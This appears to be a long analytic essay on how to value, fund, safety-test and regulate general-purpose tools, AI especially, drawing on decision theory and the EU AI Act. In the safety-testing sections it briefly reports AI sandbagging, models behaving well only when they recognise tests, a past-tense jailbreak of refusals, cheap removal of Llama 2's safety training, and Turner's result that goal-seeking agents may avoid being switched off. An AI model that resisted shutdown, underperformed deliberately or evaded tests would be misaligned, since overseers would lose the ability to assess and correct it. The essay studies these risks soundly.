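In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that OpenAI released the proof on 6 October, along with a version that the proof-checking program Lean can verify. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. The AI had therefore done more than find an overlooked old argument.

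A few months earlier, Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's general models, had worked with one researcher to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that its designers hoped would resist quantum computers. HAWK was still a candidate for a US standard after two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes the attack, which effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers count key strength in bits, so halving a strength of 128 bits would cut an attacker's work from about 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2⁶⁴. The model took 60 hours and used about $100,000 worth of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

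Whether these uses were unforeseen depends on when the assessor was writing. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019, it suggested uses such as writing assistants, translation and speech recognition. A reader of that list would not have expected proofs in complexity theory. By 2026, AI companies were advertising their models' mathematical ability, and Anthropic was offering its Mythos models to selected security specialists. An assessor in early 2026 could have listed "prove open conjectures" and "find flaws in encryption" as uses without knowing which conjecture or flaw.

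### Whether earlier scores pointed to these results

Test scores did give good reason to expect that AI would soon contribute to research in mathematics. Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark contains original problems that can take specialists hours or days. When Epoch introduced it in November 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2 per cent of them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier, which Epoch added later. OpenAI released the model shortly before publishing its proof of the conjecture.

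The scores were much less helpful for predicting how far the AI would get. Each FrontierMath question has an answer that somebody already knows and a computer can check, whereas proving the conjecture took an idea that specialists had failed to find in 24 years. A model that scores 98 per cent has answered nearly every question, so the test can't distinguish a model that could barely answer the rest from one that could also settle famous conjectures. Forecasters could see mathematics scores rising throughout 2026, but they still badly underestimated AI's chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year.

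Ease of checking may explain both these successes and the disappointing office work. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, and cryptographers can test an attack, so a system can make thousands of bad attempts as long as it eventually finds a good one. Nobody can check a research plan or a chart's design as easily, and a client may see only one attempt. This may be why benchmarks with definite answers led people to underestimate what AI could do in mathematics and overestimate what it could do in an office.

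Specialists already knew both problems well, had defined them precisely and had tried to solve them. The results are therefore good evidence that a general system can be useful for problems its early assessors never listed. They are weaker evidence about problems nobody has thought of yet, because someone would first have to notice such a problem and describe it clearly enough for a model to work on.

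The published successes also don't show how often these systems fail, since companies have little reason to announce the conjectures their models could not prove. OpenAI described an earlier collection of scientific results from GPT-5 as curated illustrations and "not a systematic sample". Epoch's benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems partly remedies this by listing unsolved problems before any model has solved them, so that readers can count the failures too.

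## Putting a value on uses that nobody can list

Even a perfect test of a tool's ability wouldn't tell a buyer what the tool is worth to her. According to the valuation objection, she can't estimate that without knowing its uses. But people often estimate how well something will turn out without listing everything that could happen. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, give the example of choosing a route to work. Nobody thinks of everything that could delay a driver, such as roadworks or ambulances, but a driver can choose without doing so if she has a good estimate of how long each route takes.

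The driver's estimate comes from earlier trips, but a new tool has no such record. Economists have therefore studied people who pay to keep their options open but cannot describe the future they are preparing for.

### What a preference for flexibility implies

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied choices between menus, which are sets of options from which a person will later pick one. Kreps assumed three things about how a person ranks menus today.

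- She can compare any two menus, and her ranking is consistent. If she prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, she prefers the first to the third.
- A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it, so extra options never hurt.
- If adding some option to a menu doesn't improve it, adding the same option to a longer version of that menu doesn't improve it either.

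Kreps proved that anyone who meets these conditions ranks menus as if she were using the formula

V(x) = Σ max U(b, s)

Here x is a menu, b is an option on it, s is a possible future situation, and U(b, s) is how good the option would be in that situation. The chooser finds the best option on the menu for each situation and adds up their U values.

Suppose the doctor is renting a spare room before her clinic opens. One lease allows only consulting, another only storage, and a third allows either.

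| Lease | First situation | Second situation | Value of the lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting only | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Storage only | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Either use | 10 | 7 | 17 |

The doctor doesn't have to say what the two situations are, because Kreps starts from her ranking of the leases and shows that some set of situations and numbers would produce that ranking. If she strictly prefers the flexible lease to each of the others, she can't be certain which use she will want.

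Dekel and colleagues point out that nobody can read meaningful probabilities off the formula, because each number combines a benefit with its probability. A value of 10 in the first situation could stand for a benefit of 20 at even odds, or a benefit of 1,000 with a chance of one in a hundred. The economists Ahn and Sarver show that an observer who also sees what the person later picks from the menu can work out the probabilities and tell whether she had completely overlooked some situations. But a funder deciding about a new tool can't wait for those later choices.

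### Situations that nobody has described

*Static Choice in the Presence of Unforeseen Contingencies* (Kreps, 1992) applied the theorem to people who know that they can't foresee everything. Kreps suggested recognising such people by how much flexibility they want to keep. Someone who thought she had foreseen every situation could write down now what to do in each. Someone who would rather leave some decisions open must expect to learn something that such a list would leave out.

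One difficulty is that very different sets of situations can explain the same ranking. Suppose the doctor could use the room for consulting, storage or teaching, and cares only about how many of the three a lease allows. The table adapts an example from Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*.

| Use | Value in situations A, B and C | Value in situations D, E and F |
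|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Storage | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Teaching | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 2 |

With situations A, B and C, a lease is worth 4 if it allows one use, 5 if it allows two and 6 if it allows all three. With D, E and F, the values are 3, 5 and 6. The leases rank in the same order either way, so we can't tell from a tenant's choice of lease which situations she has in mind.

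Dekel and colleagues solved this by adding lotteries to the menus. Suppose a lease allows either consulting or a use chosen by tossing a coin between storage and teaching, and the landlord offers to add a coin toss between consulting and storage. If the tenant's possible situations are A, B and C, the lease is still worth 5 to her, but if they are D, E and F, the addition raises its value from 4.5 to 5. How much she values the addition therefore helps to show which explanation is right. If her future preferences obey the usual rules for choosing between gambles, only one set of situations fits all her choices. The size of that set measures how uncertain she is about the future.

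They also dropped Kreps's assumption that extra options never hurt. For the clinic's reception desk, the doctor might pay more for a computer that can't play games than for a general-purpose one that can.

If the doctor can rank how good these uses would be, they may not really be unforeseen. Dekel and colleagues leave that question open, but it may not matter much for valuation. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that people who can't describe future events can still write good contracts if they can put probabilities on their future payoffs. Similarly, a buyer who could put probabilities on a tool's payoffs wouldn't need a list of its uses.

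A person can consistently pay for uses she can't name, so the valuation objection is too strong as a claim about logic. But Kreps's theorem describes consistent preferences and doesn't determine how much anyone should pay. Someone who thinks a flexible lease is worth no more than a fixed one can meet all of Kreps's conditions, and so can someone who would pay ten times as much for the flexible one. A funder needs evidence about the world to choose between these valuations.

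### The value of waiting to learn

Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) is about whether to develop land when the development is irreversible. If people will learn more about the land's value, leaving it undeveloped for now has an extra benefit, because they can still decide later.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates this with a forest that could become farmland. Keeping the forest for good is worth either 320 or 60, and keeping it for now but clearing it later is worth 140. Suppose that 320 and 60 are equally likely and that clearing the forest today brings 200. Clearing it today is then better than committing to keep it, which is worth 190 on average. But people who wait can keep the forest if it proves valuable and clear it if it doesn't, which is worth (320 + 140) / 2 = 230 on average, or 30 more than clearing it today.

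Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes the value of being able to choose after learning as

option value = expected value of the best choice − value of the choice that looks best now

If the numbers in the doctor's first table are amounts of money and already allow for how likely each situation is, the option value of her flexible lease is 17 − 12 = 5. Fisher stresses that postponing a decision has value only because the person expects to learn something. If the doctor had to choose the room's use before learning which situation she was in, the flexible lease would be worth only 12.

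Arrow and Fisher used option value as a reason to delay an investment, so it can count against buying a general tool as well as for it. Money can be spent on almost anything, so a buyer who spends it on a tool she can't return gives up a great deal of flexibility. For option value to favor the purchase, the tool has to offer more useful options than the cash did.

Estimates of option value vary a lot. The OECD chapter describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to other countries. In a 2008 survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, 158 people were asked about giving up the chance to learn more first. The compensation they wanted was over 75 per cent of what they would pay on average for the improvement. Neither result suggests a standard bonus for funders to add to the value of every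 uncertain project.

### Buying a tool in stages

Suppose a tool costs 30 and has a 10 per cent chance of yielding 200. Otherwise it yields nothing. Buying it outright loses 10 on average:

0.1 × 200 − 30 = −10

Now suppose the buyer can spend the first 3 of the 30 on a trial that reveals whether the tool works. She pays the other 27 only if it does:

−3 + 0.1 × (200 − 27) = 14.3

The staged plan is better by 24.3 because nine times out of ten she avoids spending 27 on a tool that doesn't work.

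| Chance that the tool works | Average gain from buying outright | Average gain from the staged plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −28 | −1.27 |
| 5% | −20 | 5.65 |
| 10% | −10 | 14.3 |
| 15% | 0 | 22.95 |

The trial is worth paying for if the chance of success is above about 1.7 per cent, whereas buying outright is worthwhile only if the chance is above 15 per cent. So a funder can reasonably pay for a trial of something that will probably fail.

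Real trials sometimes give wrong results. If every working tool passes but 20 per cent of useless ones also pass, the average gain at a 10 per cent chance of success falls from 14.3 to 9.44. If more than about 59 per cent of useless tools pass, the trial isn't worth its cost. The pass rate could easily be that high if the makers design the trial themselves.

This method limits how much a funder can lose on a bad guess, but she still has to guess the chance of success and the payoff. Base rates could help her estimate the chance of success if somebody had counted the failures of similar tools. The payoff is harder to estimate, and an enthusiast can make almost any project look worthwhile by raising it. At a 1 per cent chance of success, the staged plan loses 1.27 on average if the payoff is 200 but gains 0.73 if it is 400.

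### Whether to make petrol from coal

In *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, written in the early 1980s, the economists Weitzman, Newey and Rabin applied this reasoning to a crash programme to make liquid fuel from coal, which American politicians had been debating since the 1973 oil embargo. They thought the government should instead ask whether the fuel looked good enough to justify "taking a further look".

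They considered spending $10 billion on three to five full-sized plants, mainly to find out what the fuel would cost. They estimated $44 a barrel, when oil cost $30. They calculated that the programme was worth starting even if they expected the fuel to cost up to $11 a barrel more than oil in 1990. A whole industry would not be worth building at that loss, but the first plants might show that the true cost was much lower. The more often the government could review the programme and stop it, the larger the gap it could accept at the start.

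The gap in 1980 was $14, so the decision depended on future oil prices. If half the cost of the fuel rose with the price of oil and half stayed fixed, the programme was worth starting only if oil prices grew faster than 3.2 per cent a year after inflation. Weitzman and colleagues thought this plausible and recommended going ahead, but oil was cheaper in 1990 than in 1980. Their estimate of $44 also included $10 for cost overruns, without which the gap would have been only $4. The result of their careful mathematics therefore depended on guesses about oil prices and overruns.

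Weitzman and colleagues also noticed that for more than 25 years, estimates of the fuel's cost had stayed just above the price of oil, even when that price jumped. A technology that is always slightly too expensive can attract funding for a long time. They therefore wanted the government to drop the programme if the fuel's prospects got worse or merely stayed the same for some time.

In *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981), the general theory behind this study, greater uncertainty makes a project more attractive to start. Roberts and Weitzman assume that the possible benefits follow a bell curve, the funder can stop at any time, and the remaining uncertainty shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost. Under these assumptions, a project whose average benefit before costs is zero is still worth starting if the standard deviation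 of its benefits is more than about 1.25 times the remaining cost. With 30 left to spend, for example, a standard deviation of 40 would be enough.

This result is easy to abuse, because anyone can claim to be very uncertain about a tool with no known uses. It holds only if spending the money reduces the uncertainty. If the funder has spent half the budget and the range of possible benefits is as wide as at the start, they have learned much less than the theory assumes.

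### Counting the outcomes a tool makes possible

Another approach is to measure how many outcomes a tool lets someone bring about, without judging what each is worth. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed such a measure, called *empowerment*. It is the most information, in bits, that an agent can send through its actions to its own later sensor readings. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can produce.

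Suppose a robot on a grid can move one square in any of four directions or stay where it is. In the open it can reach five squares in one move, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. In a corner it can reach only three, which gives about 1.6 bits. Random results don't count because nobody can choose them, so a remote control that switches a television to a random channel has an empowerment of zero.

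To calculate empowerment, an assessor needs to know what each action leads to, how many moves ahead to look, and which results count as different. She doesn't need to know anyone's goals, so empowerment is a poor measure of worth. For example, a machine that mixes 4,096 shades of paint scores 12 bits, while a defibrillator that either restarts a heart or does nothing scores 1 bit.

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues defined a measure called POWER that does take goals into account. It is the average, over many possible goals, of how well an agent could achieve each one from its present position if it always chose the best action, leaving out any reward for the present position itself. They used POWER to study a safety problem, and proved that in some kinds of environment the best way to pursue most goals is to keep options open, which for an AI system could include avoiding being switched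 off.

POWER has nearly the same form as Kreps's formula, with possible goals in place of future situations. Kreps works backwards from a person's choices, but Turner's assessor has to decide how likely each goal is. The table shows how much this matters when a tool lets its user choose among several outcomes whose values are independent of one another.

| Outcomes to choose from | Average worth of the best one if each is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1 | Average worth of the best one if each has a 1% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth 0 |
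|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.63 |

Going from 10 outcomes to 100 makes the tool only 9 per cent more valuable in the middle column, but more than six times as valuable in the last. So a general tool is worth much more than a specialised one if valuable outcomes are rare and nobody knows which they will be. The answer depends on the weights, as it does in the no-free-lunch theorems. The table also assumes that the outcomes are unrelated. A hundred shades of paint are closer to one outcome than a hundred, because a buyer who doesn't need paint won't need any of the shades.

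### How to make a promise of general value testable

These formulas don't answer the blank-cheque objection, because a promoter can always put higher numbers into them. To answer it, the promoter has to say in advance what the funder should see by a certain date if the tool is any good, and agree with her what happens if she doesn't see it.

Take the tool that costs 30 and has a 10 per cent chance of yielding 200. Suppose its makers lend out free prototypes, and the funder watches for new uses before paying 3 for the trial. The makers say that if the tool works, there is a 60 per cent chance each year that somebody outside the company will find a new use for it. The funder thinks a useless tool would still have a 10 per cent chance of appearing to succeed this way. If the years are independent, Bayes's rule gives the following.

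| Years without a new use | Chance that the tool works |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 4.7% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 1.0% |

The trial is worth paying for only if the chance is above 1.7 per cent, so the funder should give up after three years without a new use. This is a *stopping rule*, a decision made in advance about when to stop. It will sometimes be wrong, because about 6 per cent of working tools would go three years without a new use, and about 27 per cent of useless ones would appear to have at least one.

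The makers might object that good tools often start slowly. Suppose even a working tool has only a 12 per cent chance of attracting a new use each year. Three years without a new use then lower the chance that the tool works only from 10 to 9.4 per cent, so the funder has learned almost nothing. But a slow start also delays the benefits, which makes them worth less today. At the 5 per cent interest rate that Weitzman and colleagues used, a payoff of 200 in forty years is worth about 28 now, which is less than the price of the tool even if success is certain. The makers can reply that the payoff will be larger, but they would then have to estimate its size.

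Research funders already use milestones. The U.S. Code requires the director of ARPA-E, an agency that funds risky energy research, to assess its programmes by technical milestones. According to the National Academies, its programme directors must also recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations. But they can change a project's milestones, budget and timetable along the way. This is sensible when researchers learn that the original plan was wrong, but it can also let a failing project continue. Publishing the old milestone next to the new one would let outsiders see how often milestones change.

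Tools with no fixed purpose are especially hard to abandon. *Real options and real tradeoffs* (Adner and Levinthal, 2004) distinguishes an investment that leads to a known set of further investments from a search that may turn up entirely new ones. An oil company that drills a dry well knows that the well has failed. But when a general tool fails at one job, its promoters can suggest another, so no single failure shows that they should stop. A funder can deal with this by limiting the total time and money instead of setting a target for any particular use. The makers can then try any use they like, but they have to find one that works before the time or money runs out.

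A funder can check the claim that a tool is general by counting the uses outsiders find for it. Makers can nearly always find something to do with their own tool, and in the dispute over forecasting grants, the one public example of influence involved the organisation that was paying for the research. Better evidence comes from people who spend their own money or time on the tool and are still using it a year later. If the makers publish a list of expected uses at the start, anyone can later count the uses that weren't on it. The makers and the funder should also agree beforehand on what counts as a separate use, or the makers could count every customer as a new one. The count measures only breadth, and one use may be worth more than all the others together, so the funder should also ask users what they would pay to keep the tool.

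## Safety testing and law when a system has no fixed purpose

A funder who misjudges a general tool loses money, but a mistake about the tool's safety can hurt people who never chose to use it. Engineers usually test a product's safety by starting from what it is for, so some critics of AI conclude that nobody can test the safety of a system meant for everything. Lawmakers faced a similar problem when they wrote the EU's AI Act.

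### Testing without a specification

Gebru and Torres, a computer scientist and a philosopher, argued in *First Monday* in 2024 that engineers have standard ways to evaluate a system with specific applications, but that for an undefined system such as AGI, "one cannot design appropriate tests" to find out what it should and should not be used for (summarised and quoted in Jaiswal, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, 2025). They want researchers to work on defined tasks for which safety protocols can be developed.

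*Are there lessons from high reliability engineering for AGI?*, a post by a former engineer, shows how a specification gives testers definite requirements to check. At the writer's old firm, a component had to output a certain measurement every few milliseconds, with limited noise and drift, under stated environmental conditions. A bridge must stay up and sway no more than a set amount under a given load and wind. Nobody could write such a specification for an AI that runs a company, because the owner wants the AI to work out for itself what to do.

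A more precise definition of general intelligence doesn't supply the missing specification. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI as matching a well-educated adult on ten mental abilities, and scored GPT-5 at 57 per cent. On a podcast that December, Hanna and Bender dismissed this as an attempt to paper over the objection that AGI is an "unscoped technology". They were right that the definition doesn't answer the objection, since a safety tester can't use a score for memory or reasoning to work out who will use the system or what it will control.

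In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) describe a related habit they call "generality debt". Researchers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for, which creates more work later. They list eight meanings of "general", including handling many tasks, accepting many kinds of data and coping with tasks absent from training. LeCun and Hassabis were partly arguing about which meaning to use. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask researchers to state many highly specific goals instead of pursuing AGI. They admit that a better account of AGI might be enough, such as one that grades systems in levels and links each level to particular risks, but they think the term attracts too much hype.

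Giving future systems specific goals would make them easier to test. But general systems already have at least 700 million weekly users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), so regulators need some way to test those too.

Another problem with the objection is that a system with no fixed purpose can still have defined operating conditions. A British wall socket has no fixed purpose, but it has a limit of 13 amps, and a fuse in the plug cuts off an appliance that draws much more. An electrician can therefore check the socket for shock and fire risks without asking what the householder will plug in. An AI developer can also set limits, for example by letting a system read files but not delete them, and then test the system within those limits. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly recommends assessing the whole system with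 the permissions and components it will have in use. However, such limits are less effective for AI than for sockets, because a system that can only write text can still give somebody instructions for making a poison.

### Testing for harms instead of uses

Defenders of general systems can reply that a safety test needs a list of harms, not a list of uses. The doctor can't list her future office manager's tasks, but she can find out whether a candidate has stolen from earlier employers. Bengio and colleagues describe two common ways to draw up such a list for AI. A risk taxonomy sorts possible harms into categories, while in *threat modelling* testers work out how a harm could come about. If the harm is a biological weapon made by a beginner, testers can list the stages where beginners usually fail and check how much the model helps at each.

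This is a good answer to the claim that testing is impossible, because many uses can lead to the same few harms. But testers can still overlook a harm, or a way it could arise. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Most testers would plan to check for unsafe medical advice, but few would have thought to do so after a change of tone.

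A failed attempt also doesn't prove inability. People often discover a model's abilities, and ways around its safeguards, after its release. Some models that refused a harmful request answered it when researchers put it in the past tense. Models have also deliberately underperformed in experiments, which researchers call *sandbagging*, and they now distinguish tests from real use more often. Cohen, Kolt and Bengio, writing with two colleagues in *Science* in 2024, argued that governments should prepare for AI systems that nobody can safely test. A very capable system that plans far ahead might behave well whenever it recognised a test, and a test realistic enough to fool it might let it do real damage.

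Even a system that isn't trying to deceive anyone may need an impractical number of tests. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that testing alone is not enough to assure the safety of computer systems that pose significant risks. One reason is that n independent trials without a failure can rule out only failure rates above about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. A system that fails with probability p on each trial gets through all n without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5 per cent when p is about 3/n.

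| Trials without a failure | Failure rate she can't rule out | Failures at that rate in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 100 |

The calculation assumes that the trials are a random sample of real conversations, but a new general system has no known distribution of problems to sample from. It also assumes that nobody is looking for questions that make the system fail. Engineers in older safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability targets, whereas Bengio and colleagues report that nobody can yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour.

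They conclude that current methods are unreliable for finding out both what models can do and how they tend to behave. They cite a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions. Without a failure rate, this shows only that high scores did not prevent such answers.

Harm-based tests are better at showing that a system is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. Developers can allow for this by treating an unclear result as a warning. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would give beginners meaningful help with biological weapons.

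### Intended purpose in European law

European product law relies heavily on a product's *intended purpose*, broadly the use its maker specifies in the instructions and advertising. The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, applies the same idea to AI systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose but general-purpose models by their capabilities. A system can count as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component of a regulated product or for a listed use such as recruitment.

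Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 but kept this approach. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the new definition of a safety component refers to "an intended purpose of preventing or mitigating risks to health and safety". The definition also still covers systems whose failure would endanger people.

Intended purpose is a poor guide when the user chooses the purpose. Suppose the doctor asks a general chatbot to rank applicants for a job in her office. Recruitment is a high-risk use, but the chatbot's maker may never have intended it. Under Article 25 of the Act, someone who gives a general system a new, high-risk purpose takes on its provider's duties. The doctor would then be responsible for a model she doesn't understand, and its maker wouldn't know how she was using it. Lawmakers tried to narrow this gap by adding a chapter on general-purpose models to the Commission's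 2021 proposal. The chapter now requires companies to tell businesses that build on their models what the models can and can't do.

One of the 2026 amendments is based on harm instead of purpose. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems designed to produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Orrick explains that the ban also covers other systems if people could foreseeably and repeatedly get such output from them and the maker has not taken reasonable precautions. A general image generator can therefore be banned even if its maker intended it for something else. But lawmakers could write this rule only because they already knew about the harm.

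### Computing power as a stand-in for generality

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes the EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The definition doesn't say how many tasks are enough or what makes two tasks distinct. Other definitions don't settle these questions either. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) cites a 2023 review of 28 academic and policy definitions that found little agreement among them.

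The European Commission published guidelines in July 2025. As Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission decided that it could not feasibly list the characteristics that make a model general-purpose. It uses training compute instead, which is the number of arithmetic operations that went into training the model. A common estimate for language models is

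training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the words or word fragments it trains on. A model with 1 billion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens needs about 10²³ operations. The table follows the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

| Training compute | What the Commission assumes | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10²³ operations, if the model can generate language, or images or video from text | The model is general-purpose | A narrow model may not qualify, and a smaller but general one may |
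| Over 10²⁵ operations | The model has capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and so poses "systemic risk" | The provider can argue against this, and the Commission can add smaller models to the list |

The two thresholds have different legal standing. The lower one appears only in the guidelines, which are not binding, and Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that it was 10²² in an earlier draft. A tenfold change between drafts suggests no obvious point at which models become general. Under the guidelines, for example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that only transcribes speech would not count as general-purpose. The higher threshold is in the Act itself, and Orrick lists no change to it for 2026.

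Companies whose models exceed the higher threshold must test them for dangers, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Many of these companies follow a Code of Practice, under which they look for four kinds of harm, as well as any others: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the AI. The threshold determines which companies must do the fullest harm-based testing, but a model that exceeds it isn't necessarily unsafe.

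Compute is useful for this because a company knows the figure before there is a model to test. Recital 112 of the Act, which Hannes Snellman reproduces, notes that developers have to allocate computing resources before training starts. Compute is also easier to calculate than breadth, and with similar methods and data, more of it usually produces a more capable model. It is only a rough guide, but it may be good enough for deciding whom to inspect.

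### What computing power leaves out

The Commission itself calls training compute an "imperfect proxy", as Slaughter and May report in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. It is imperfect partly because training methods improve. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations could match one trained with 10²⁵ a little over two years earlier.

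Systems can also improve without more training. Bengio and colleagues warn that developers can now raise a model's capabilities by using more compute when it answers, and thresholds based on training compute don't count this. Better software around a model can help too, as it did for GPT-6 on ARC-AGI-3.

A specialised model may also be dangerous at a lower level of compute. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate ESM3, a protein-design model, because of its advanced capabilities, even though training it took about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the higher threshold. The criteria for designation, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, include a model's benchmark results and number of users as well as its size. But someone has to notice the model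 first, a task that a threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

Compute is a particularly bad measure of how much a modification changes a model's risk, because even small changes can matter. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes its provider only if the change takes more than a third of the original training compute. But in 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 chat models for less than $200.

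Critics also disagree about which way the threshold should move. Lawmakers should lower it as training becomes more efficient if they want to catch every model above a fixed level of danger, but raise it as companies train larger models if they want to catch only the leading ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶ and notes that regulators rely on figures companies report themselves.

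The Act favours the second aim, because it compares a model's capabilities with those of the most advanced models. A model could therefore drop out of the category without becoming less capable. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the category may change partly because society adapts to more advanced models. That is reasonable for a model that finds software flaws, since programmers can fix them. It is less convincing for a model that explains how to make a poison, because the poison will be as harmful in ten years as it is today.

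The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

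Those staff have no agreed limit to enforce. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major regulatory framework defines "acceptable risk" in measurable terms. Under the Code of Practice, companies should set measurable risk levels, but *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) finds too little guidance on how to do this. The companies mostly choose their own limits, and the Commission must judge whether those limits are strict enough.
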